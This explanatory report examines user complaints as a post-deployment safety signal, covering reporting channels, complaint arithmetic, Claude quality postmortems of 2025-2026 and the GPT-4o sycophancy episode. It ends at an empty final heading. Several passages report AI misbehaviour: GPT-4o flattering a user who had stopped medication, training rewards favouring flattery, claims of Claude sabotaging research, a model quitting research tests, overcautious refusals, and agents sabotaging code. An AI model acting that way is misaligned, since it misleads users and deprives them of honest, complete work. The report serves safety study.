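# User complaints about AI systems as a safety signal: when to escalate them and what their volume shows

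## How a bad experience becomes a safety signal

User complaints are one way developers and regulators learn that an AI system has gone wrong after release. A person who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot, or whose relative comes to harm while using one, can press a feedback button, write to the company's helpdesk, post about it online or fill in a public agency's form. Developers test their systems before release and run automated checks afterwards, but they cannot foresee every use that millions of people will find for a general-purpose system. Other industries have relied on such reports for decades. US health agencies collect reports of suspected vaccine reactions, and aviation has its own system for reporting safety problems.

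Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that AI needs a similar reporting system, and know of no public one in mainstream use. They start from the premise that many similar reports might imply a fault in an AI system, even though one person's bad experience does not by itself.

### Complaints, signals and incidents

A complaint is a report, made through any channel by a user or someone acting for one, that an AI system behaved badly or caused harm. A rating is a one-click judgment of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each gives one person's view, which may be mistaken.

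An incident, by contrast, is an event that somebody has confirmed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines an AI incident on its page *Name it to tame it* as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, for example to health, rights or property. It calls an event a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. On any of these definitions, a complaint that a chatbot talked a man out of taking his medication is a claim that someone needs to check. It becomes an incident once someone has read the conversation and confirmed what followed.

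A signal is a pattern in complaints that justifies investigation but does not yet prove a fault or its cause. The term comes from drug safety. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden looks for side effects in the World Health Organization's global database. UMC's *What is a signal?* describes a signal as "essentially only a hypothesis", usually drawn from more than one report. Escalation means passing a complaint, or a pattern of complaints, to people with the authority to investigate, change or withdraw the system.

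### Who sees a complaint, and what it carries

| Channel | Who sees it | What it usually carries |
|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | The developer's product and research staff, mostly as totals | A vote; in some products also the conversation and a category |
| In-product report commands | The developer's engineers or safety reviewers | The conversation, sometimes with a written explanation |
| Helpdesk tickets | Support staff | The user's contact details and own account of events |
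| Public posts | Anyone, including journalists | A story, often with screenshots; seldom the exact model version |
| Regulators' complaint forms | Agency staff and other law enforcement bodies | Names, the company, the product and any payment |

Feedback features that look similar can collect very different amounts of information. Anthropic's *Data usage* page for Claude Code, its programming tool, describes a pop-up that asks how the session is going and records only the rating unless the user agrees to share a transcript. The tool's feedback command sends the company the full conversation history, including code, and can also open an entry on a public website. When a user gives a thumbs-down in Anthropic's commercial chat products, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it, according to *Is my data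 used for model training?*. Removing that link protects the user but presumably makes it hard for an analyst to find out what happened next, or whether ten thumbs-down came from ten people.

ChatGPT users start a safety report with the same thumbs-down button they use to complain about style. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells them to tap it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". On its help page, OpenAI says this route is for content that may break its terms or the law. A user who has come to believe something false and frightening after weeks of conversation might not think of the problem in those terms.

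The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) puts each report it receives into Consumer Sentinel, a database open to local, state and federal law enforcement. FTC staff use the reports to look for patterns and build cases. The FTC cannot resolve individual reports, so a person who files one should not expect a remedy.

Who runs a channel also affects what a complaint can lead to. Dai and colleagues point out that a developer knows when it changed the system and can reverse the change, but can also ignore what it finds. An outside body can apply legal or media pressure, but it has little information beyond the reports themselves. A hospital that buys an AI tool is somewhere in between, since it can change how its staff use the tool and press the supplier for a fix.

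### The steps from exposure to escalation

Cases drop out at every step between a fault in an AI system and an escalated complaint. A person has to encounter the fault, suffer harm, recognise the harm, attribute it to the system and report it. Someone else then has to classify the report and escalate it.

People who don't use an AI system can still be exposed to its faults. An AI note-taking tool for doctors can affect patients, who don't have access to the thumbs-down button in the doctor's software. Exposure also doesn't always lead to harm. If a user notices an absurd drug dose in time and shrugs it off, nobody has a grievance, but the fault remains and can affect the next user.

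Harm from an AI system can be hard for users to recognise. Someone who acts on a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, and someone flattered by a chatbot may enjoy it. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they did not know how others had experienced it.

People can miss the cause of a bad experience or blame the wrong one. A rejected loan applicant may not know that an algorithm made the decision, and so never complain about the algorithm. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, a review of how health services detect side effects, describes 81 patients whose jawbone damage was blamed only on bisphosphonates, a class of bone drugs, although they had also received chemotherapy, corticosteroids or both.

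Researchers have measured losses at the reporting step better than losses at the other steps. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. The users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and left a rating in 2% of conversations. Those ratings include praise, and most turns presumably gave no cause for complaint, so the 0.6% does not measure how often harmed people report. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 people about feedback in ChatGPT, some 78 respondents explained why they had never sent any. About 35% of them did not know that they could, and 27% lacked the time or interest.

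Whether users report a harm also depends on the design of the feedback tool. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8 of 40 popular products with generative AI features had no feedback mechanism. In the same study, 13 eBay users tried a trial feedback tool while imagining various problems. Those with an unhelpful answer to report readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some of those with a serious harm to report thought the thumbs were for voting, and searched the menus for a way to report it or reach customer support. A sample of 13 users from one company is too limited to show how often this happens, but it suggests that thumbs ratings can miss serious cases. Feedback tools can also be off by default, as Anthropic's Claude Code feedback command is for customers who use Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or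 Microsoft's cloud services.

The reporting rate, or the share of harmed people who report the harm, varies widely between fields. Spontaneous reporting misses about 95% of adverse drug reactions, according to an estimate in *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* found that victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of instances, but that includes complaints to the seller or the bank, which a regulator may never see. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. That rate is a poor guide to how chatbot users behave, because the collisions are reported by trained staff who have several overlapping ways to do so.

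Someone has to classify each complaint, but the form may not have collected the information they need. Frik and colleagues found that feedback forms with preset categories always included some for the quality of the answer, but only sometimes included any for harm, bias or offensive content. A report of dangerous advice can therefore end up under "inaccurate". In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that fixing a fault requires knowing the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most of the systems recorded only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

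Escalation can fail even when an organisation answers every complaint. Dai and colleagues contrast a US database of complaints about banks with one of reported vaccine reactions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from reading the complaints together. Health agencies watch the vaccine database for reactions that are reported unusually often. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the added risk appeared to be limited to younger men, which no doctor could have seen from a handful of cases. OpenAI aims to review user reports "as quickly as possible", according to its *Transparency & content moderation* page, but sets no deadline with that goal.

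### What goes into a count of complaints

A short formula puts these losses together with the complaints that are mistaken:

expected complaints = N × [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Here N is the number of users, p is the share the system harms in a given period, r is the reporting rate, and f is the rate of false reports. A report is false if the person did not suffer the harm described or the system did not cause it, even if the person reported it honestly. The first product inside the brackets gives the true complaints and the second gives the false ones.

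The reporting rate, r, combines several steps between harm and complaint. If 40% of harmed users recognise the harm, half of those blame the chatbot, and a tenth of those file a complaint, then r is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%.

Suppose a chatbot has 2 million weekly users and harms 0.05% of them, or 1,000 people, each week. If 2% of those people complain, the company receives 20 complaints from users who were harmed. If 1 in 100,000 of the other 1,999,000 users files a false report, it receives about 20 more. The total, about 40 complaints a week, is the company's baseline, the number to expect when nothing has changed.

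| What changes | Harmed users | True complaints | False reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| The share of users harmed doubles | 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A news story doubles both reporting rates | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| The number of users doubles | 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| The share harmed doubles, but a redesign hides the report button and halves both reporting rates | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

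Complaints rise by 20 when the danger doubles, but by 40 when a news story appears and harm stays the same. In the last row, complaints fall by a quarter although twice as many people are harmed. The fourth row shows that growth in use looks like a worsening product unless the number of complaints is divided by the number of users, sessions, vehicles or doses they came from.

False reports make up half the baseline because unharmed users outnumber harmed ones by about 2,000 to 1. Even a tiny error rate among unharmed users produces as many complaints as the real cases do. The share of false reports grows as the harm becomes rarer. If the chatbot harmed only 100 people a week, the company would receive about 2 true complaints and 20 false ones.

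Working backwards from the total is even harder, because the company does not know p, r or f. Forty complaints could come from a chatbot that harms nobody, if 1 user in 50,000 files a false report, or from one that harms 4,000 people a week, if 1% of them complain and nobody files a false report. The formula also gives everyone the same chance of complaining, although some groups report far more readily than others, and it does not account for an organised campaign in which one person files fifty reports.

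### When publicity produces the complaints

The news story in the table is an example of stimulated reporting, a rise in complaints caused by publicity or easier filing rather than more harm. Drug regulators know it well. According to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a 2001 warning drew attention to it. The paper suggests that such increases may reflect what health professionals had learned to look for.

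*The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) traced a larger rise month by month. In 2017 New Zealand's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, which officials called pharmaceutically identical to the old one. In the five months before any press coverage, the national monitoring centre received an average of 6 adverse reaction reports a month. The average rose to about 25 during a run of newspaper stories and to 79 during four months of television coverage, then fell towards its old level. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24.

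The paper attributes the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a drug to make them ill begin to feel ill, or blame it for symptoms they would have had anyway. If that is right, many of the patients were really suffering, but their complaints still count as false reports in the formula because the new pills had not caused the symptoms. A monthly count cannot separate those patients from others who had felt worse since the switch and learned only from television that they could report it. Reports of dizziness, which the broadcasts did not mention, also rose, from 0.2 a month to 7.

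The same ambiguity affects complaints about AI. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which automatically sorts public posts about AI harms, found surges of posts about privacy, security and grief over AI companions after product releases and other events on the platforms. The paper treats these surges as immediate feedback on design choices. They may well be, but a release can also bring in new users (N), introduce new faults (p) and prompt more people to post about their experiences (r), all in the same week.

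Stimulated complaints are still useful because they give investigators more cases to examine. When the news story doubles the reporting rates for the imaginary chatbot, investigators have 40 true cases instead of 20, though they can't tell from the rise whether the danger has grown.

Anyone who receives complaints therefore has to decide when they should trigger action and what their number shows. A severity trigger escalates a single complaint if the alleged harm is grave enough. It needs no baseline, and it could pick out one report of a suicide from the 40 complaints in an ordinary week. A volume trigger escalates when complaints of one kind exceed a set number or rate. It can catch harms too mild or too scattered for any one report to stand out, but setting the threshold requires knowing the baseline, and interpreting an alarm requires knowing whether the chatbot was in the news that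 week.

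## Complaints that revealed faults in Claude in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, had got worse. Anthropic's tests showed little or nothing wrong at first, but both times the users were right, and the company later published an engineering postmortem explaining what had gone wrong. Claude had been writing worse code and giving odd or forgetful answers, and most of the complaints were about lost time and money rather than danger.

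### Three server bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the software that runs Claude on its servers. The first began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up some servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. About 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

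The second bug began on 25 August, when a faulty setting made Claude occasionally produce tokens that didn't belong in the answer. A reply to a question in English might contain a Thai word, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault appeared on 26 August. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, then picking at random among the more likely ones. To save time, some of Claude's servers used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens. A flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results. A workaround had hidden this flaw since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

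Users began reporting worse answers in early August. By late August, according to the postmortem, the reports were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the start of a formal incident slightly later, to about the first week of September. Anthropic fixed most of the trouble between 2 and 4 September. The log's first entry, on 9 September, came five weeks after the first bug, and Anthropic published the postmortem by 17 September.

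### Three product changes in 2026

The second episode involved Claude Code and two related products. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models, while the models themselves had not changed.

An "effort" setting controls how much Claude reasons before it answers. In February 2026 Anthropic set the default to high for its new Opus 4.6 model. Some users then complained that Claude thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, and users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company added notices and a selector to show users that they could raise the effort again, but most stayed on medium. It restored the higher default on 7 April.

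In the next change, on 26 March, Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Claude normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude had less and less record of why it was doing its work, and users saw it repeat itself and make strange choices. The deletions also forced the system to process text it could otherwise have reused, which Anthropic believes is why some people hit their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

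On 16 April, alongside the new Opus 4.7 model, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it reads a file or runs a command) and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

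| Fault | Began | Main fix | Days | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation |
| Stray tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors |
| Faulty shortcut for choosing tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (12 September for the Opus 3 model) | 9 (17) | Answers that went wrong unpredictably |
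| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits reached early |
| Length instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

In 2025 about three weeks passed between the first complaints and the investigation, and the main fixes came soon after it. In 2026 Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, within days of the first change, but did not reverse that change until April. Starting early evidently did not help much while engineers could not reproduce the problems users described.

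### Why early reports looked like normal variation

In both episodes, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the first reports from normal variation in user feedback. Claude chooses its words partly at random, so it sometimes answers a prompt badly an hour after answering it well. In any given week, some users will therefore think Claude has got worse, and a fault in 0.8% of one model's requests adds little to that baseline of complaints. Neither postmortem gives weekly complaint counts, so outsiders can't calculate how far complaints rose above the baseline or when a volume trigger would have gone off.

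A trigger might not have been enough. Negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, the day a routine-looking change sent more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's staff knew that complaints were rising online but had no clear way to link them to particular changes. A dated list of recent changes next to the complaint counts might have shortened the search for the cause.

The reports also contradicted each other. In 2025, if a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so one person could get poor responses all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during the episode. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services were much less likely to encounter the routing error, and the second and third bugs did not affect them. In 2026, the lower effort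 setting affected people who kept the default, while the deletion bug affected only those who had left a session idle for an hour. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

A single total of complaints that Claude has got worse would mix all of these faults. Separate counts for stray characters, forgetfulness after a break and early usage limits would probably have pointed to separate causes sooner. The 2025 bug with the most recognisable symptom, stray characters, lasted 8 days and the routing error lasted 30, but two cases are too few to show that bugs with recognisable symptoms generally end sooner.

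### Why tests missed the faults

Anthropic tests Claude on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and tries new software on small groups first. In 2025 the benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong word may annoy a reader without making the final answer incorrect. The compiler bug was even harder to catch because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations had run before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

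The deletion bug of 2026 got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

Anthropic knew from its own tests that lowering the effort setting to medium slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter, but it misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* still counts the change among three faults that internal tests failed to catch. From the complaints, Anthropic learned whether users valued intelligence or speed more, which no benchmark could have shown.

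### Privacy and useful reports

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation. They limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, especially those not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they also meant that engineers often could not see the bad answers people were complaining about. If someone posts online that Claude was useless this morning, an engineer has no conversation to examine and cannot reproduce the problem.

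Submitting the conversation solves that problem for one case at a time. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic asked users to keep sending reports through the thumbs-down button or Claude Code's "/bug" command. In 2026 it said that people who used the "/feedback" command or posted specific, reproducible examples online had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". A reproducible example includes enough detail for an engineer to run the same task and see the same failure, then undo recent changes until the failure goes away. Specific reports can also show that a fault is more widespread than engineers thought. After Anthropic removed the faulty shortcut from its Haiku 3.5 model, staff noticed that complaints about another model, Opus 3, fitted the same bug, and they removed the shortcut there too.

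Submitted conversations may differ from the rest because some people cannot share theirs. Programmers who work on confidential code, for example, have good reason not to send it to anyone. Letting engineers read more conversations without asking would fix this, but it would reduce the privacy of everyone who had never complained. Anthropic promised tools to investigate public reports "without sacrificing user privacy", but did not explain how they would work.

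Users can also analyse their own records. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. She found that Claude had shifted from reading several files before making changes to editing straight away. Such users can publish their measurements and keep their code private, but the analysis takes far more skill and effort than one could expect of most complainants.

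### When complaints pointed the wrong way

Anthropic made the 4 March change in response to complaints that Claude was too slow. Users who were happy to wait for better answers presumably had nothing to report until the change, and then they complained too. Both groups were right about their own experience, but a developer that responds to whichever complaint is loudest can cause new complaints from other users.

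Users identified symptoms more reliably than causes. Laurenzo's post linked the decline to a reduction in Claude's reasoning and pointed to updates in February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that one of those updates hid the reasoning but did not reduce it. The postmortem later confirmed other faults that fit many of the symptoms she described.

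Some weaker evidence also circulated with the complaints. The testing platform BridgeBench reported that Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount* reports that the outside researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the two runs had used different sets of tasks. Performance had changed only modestly on the tasks that could be compared directly.

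After the postmortem, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison concluded that the high volume of complaints "was grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026). That is a fair conclusion about whether something was wrong, but the volume did not show how many faults there were or what had caused them. Anthropic has repeatedly denied a popular theory that it was deliberately weakening Claude to save computing power.

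### What critics said and what Anthropic changed

Much of the criticism was about how Anthropic treated people while it investigated. In mid-April, Cherny defended the lower effort setting as a response to user feedback and said Anthropic had notified users in a pop-up (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Nine days later, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Some users said they felt "gaslit", according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Nolan he was glad of the explanation but that taking a month to publish it was "crummy".

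LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of silently degrading the tool for seven weeks. Anthropic announced the March change, so "silently" is unfair there, but the article is right that developers need to hear about a problem while it is happening. If Anthropic had said it was investigating, they would have known to check Claude's work more carefully, even before the company knew the cause.

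The postmortem may also be incomplete. Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to late February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. In early February the company had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason. One Hacker News user read a comment there by Cherny (bcherny) as admitting that this feature sometimes allotted too little reasoning, and asked under it why he had not said so on Laurenzo's original complaint. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

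After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve the public. These tests may have helped in 2026, when the company could immediately confirm that its servers were not to blame, but they did not catch faults in the software around the model. Anthropic then promised to have more staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public, to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude's standing instructions, and to release riskier changes gradually. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

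### Later complaints in 2026

Complaints continued after April, though not always about bugs. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, notes that Claude Code users filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals in April, the month Opus 4.7 came out, more than in any earlier month on record. The dispute over Claude Code was in the news that month, so some of the rise may be stimulated reporting. Opus 5 followed in July, and within a week users complained that it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.7 after 42 days and Opus 5 after 60, but those intervals don't show whether complaints prompted the replacements. Maier's main objection is that customers cannot check the quality of a hosted model for themselves.

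In June, Anthropic deliberately made its new Claude Fable 5 model give less effective help with building advanced AI systems, with no notice to users in its answers. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics found out from a paragraph in the 319-page document that Anthropic published with the model. They objected within hours, and by the next day the company had apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The critics were responding to a disclosure and did not have to infer the policy from weak answers.

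That history made a new round of accusations in November harder to judge. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a software executive and former Anthropic employee, posted that Claude would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people used it for research. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the post reached 2.5 million views and that other developers soon added their own accounts. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, also complained but later explained that he was objecting to a different feature. The complaints covered a range of uses, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026).

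Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage users. It said it had removed the hidden safeguards in June, and it attributed some of the new reports to an overcautious model (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*). The complaints may still describe a real problem. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites the company's own finding that a related model, Mythos 5.2, quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user who sees an assistant give up without knowing why might reasonably call it sabotage.

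None of these later disputes has so far turned out to involve an accidental fault like those of 2025 and early 2026, so they can't settle whether Anthropic's new tests and gradual releases now catch such faults before users do.

### Faults that users may not notice

Claude Code's users were unusually well placed to spot a decline. Many used the tool for hours a day and could compare it with the month before, and they could tell something was wrong as soon as code failed to run. Even so, the routing error took 30 days to fix. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about a medicine has no earlier answers to compare with the one they get.

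Even programmers can miss faults that matter for safety, because code with a security hole often runs normally until somebody attacks it. Nolan reports that the security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of the coding tasks it tested, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Such a steady rate would not produce a surge of complaints, however serious the holes were. Kennedy warned that novice developers in particular would not catch the flaws.

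Faults are harder to notice when people hand whole jobs to an AI. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ observed that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but can stay hidden in an automated process until several tasks later. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of frontier models sabotaging code and mislabelling while acting as autonomous agents. Someone who sees only the finished work might notice nothing to complain about until the damage appears, and might not connect it to the AI by then.

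The methods that helped in 2025 and 2026 would also help with a safety fault once somebody had reported it. Engineers would still want the conversation, a way to reproduce the failure and a list of recent changes. But a developer can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its system is safe. Some faults are even pleasant for the user, like the flattery that followed OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025.

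## User ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against their interest. OpenAI found that one update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was "proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

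A user in that position has little reason to complain, because the answer is pleasant and someone who believes it does not think anything has gone wrong. The reporting rate can therefore fall close to zero. Some harmed users may even press thumbs-up, so the faulty answer is recorded as a good one.

### Emails to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025

One of OpenAI's first warnings came in emails that resembled fan mail. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes an influx of puzzling emails in March 2025 to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other company leaders. The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human being, and believed it was explaining the secrets of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to several senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon,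 the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company had not seen before.

The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, but they do not describe any change that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in response to the emails before the next update in April. OpenAI also could not easily tell how many other users were having such conversations, because its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

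The people who wrote the emails thought ChatGPT was behaving wonderfully, so they were not complaining. A severity trigger that requires an alleged harm and a volume trigger that counts complaints would both have missed these emails. They were alarming only to a reader who asked why a chatbot was persuading people of such things. A rule that escalates messages by subject, even when the writer is pleased, might have caught them.

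Research that OpenAI began with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024 gave another reason to be wary of user enthusiasm. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more, but either way heavy use did not show that a user was doing well.

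### Ratings as a training reward

OpenAI updates a model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Among other things, the signals cover whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

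Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o before that. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI trained the model. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose sharply. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

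OpenAI believes that the April changes, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A new reward can have that effect even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The combined reward is:

R = (1 − w) × primary score + w × ratings score

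Here w is the share of the weight that goes to ratings.

| Weight on ratings (w) | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Honest |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The favoured answer switches when w passes one third. Engineers could increase the weight on ratings up to that point without seeing a switch, and a small further increase would then cause one. If other changes also slightly favour agreeable answers, the switch happens at a lower weight. That fits OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial individually.

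The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the training probably made the problem worse by exploiting the ratings. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and used its predictions as the reward. Reinforcement learning tends to find the easiest way to raise a score, and agreeing with someone is often easier than giving them a better answer. Lambert also cites the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer; a stranger rating the reply about radio signals would not have been flattered by it.

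The study of Cider Chat found that few users rate answers. Those who do may have unusual tastes, and Lambert wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. If these users particularly like being agreed with, a reward based on their ratings would train the model to agree with everyone.

How much the ratings contributed remains uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its postmortem includes no comparison of the update with and without the ratings reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company reached a firmer conclusion and blamed the heavy weight that training had given to conversations users liked.

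### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving a new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with other users'. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

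HH also did well on OpenAI's pre-release benchmarks. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

The trial with real users could not fill that gap. OpenAI had trained HH with a new reward for answers that earned a thumbs-up, then used thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage to judge whether HH was an improvement. A flattering model would do well in both training and the trial, so the trial added little independent evidence.

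Staff also checked each new version by spending time talking to it. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH "felt off" and was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but that would mean the warning didn't reach the people who could act on it.

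OpenAI launched the model because users in the trial had liked it, and a week later described the decision as "the wrong call". Lambert has some sympathy for OpenAI, because a company with perhaps hundreds of measurements in a model's favour will find it hard to stop a launch over a hunch, and models that feel slightly odd are common. But he also quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who holds that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right", because the company is measuring the wrong thing. One bad launch can't establish that as a general rule, since nobody has published how often testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out fine.

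### Two days of monitoring and a rollback

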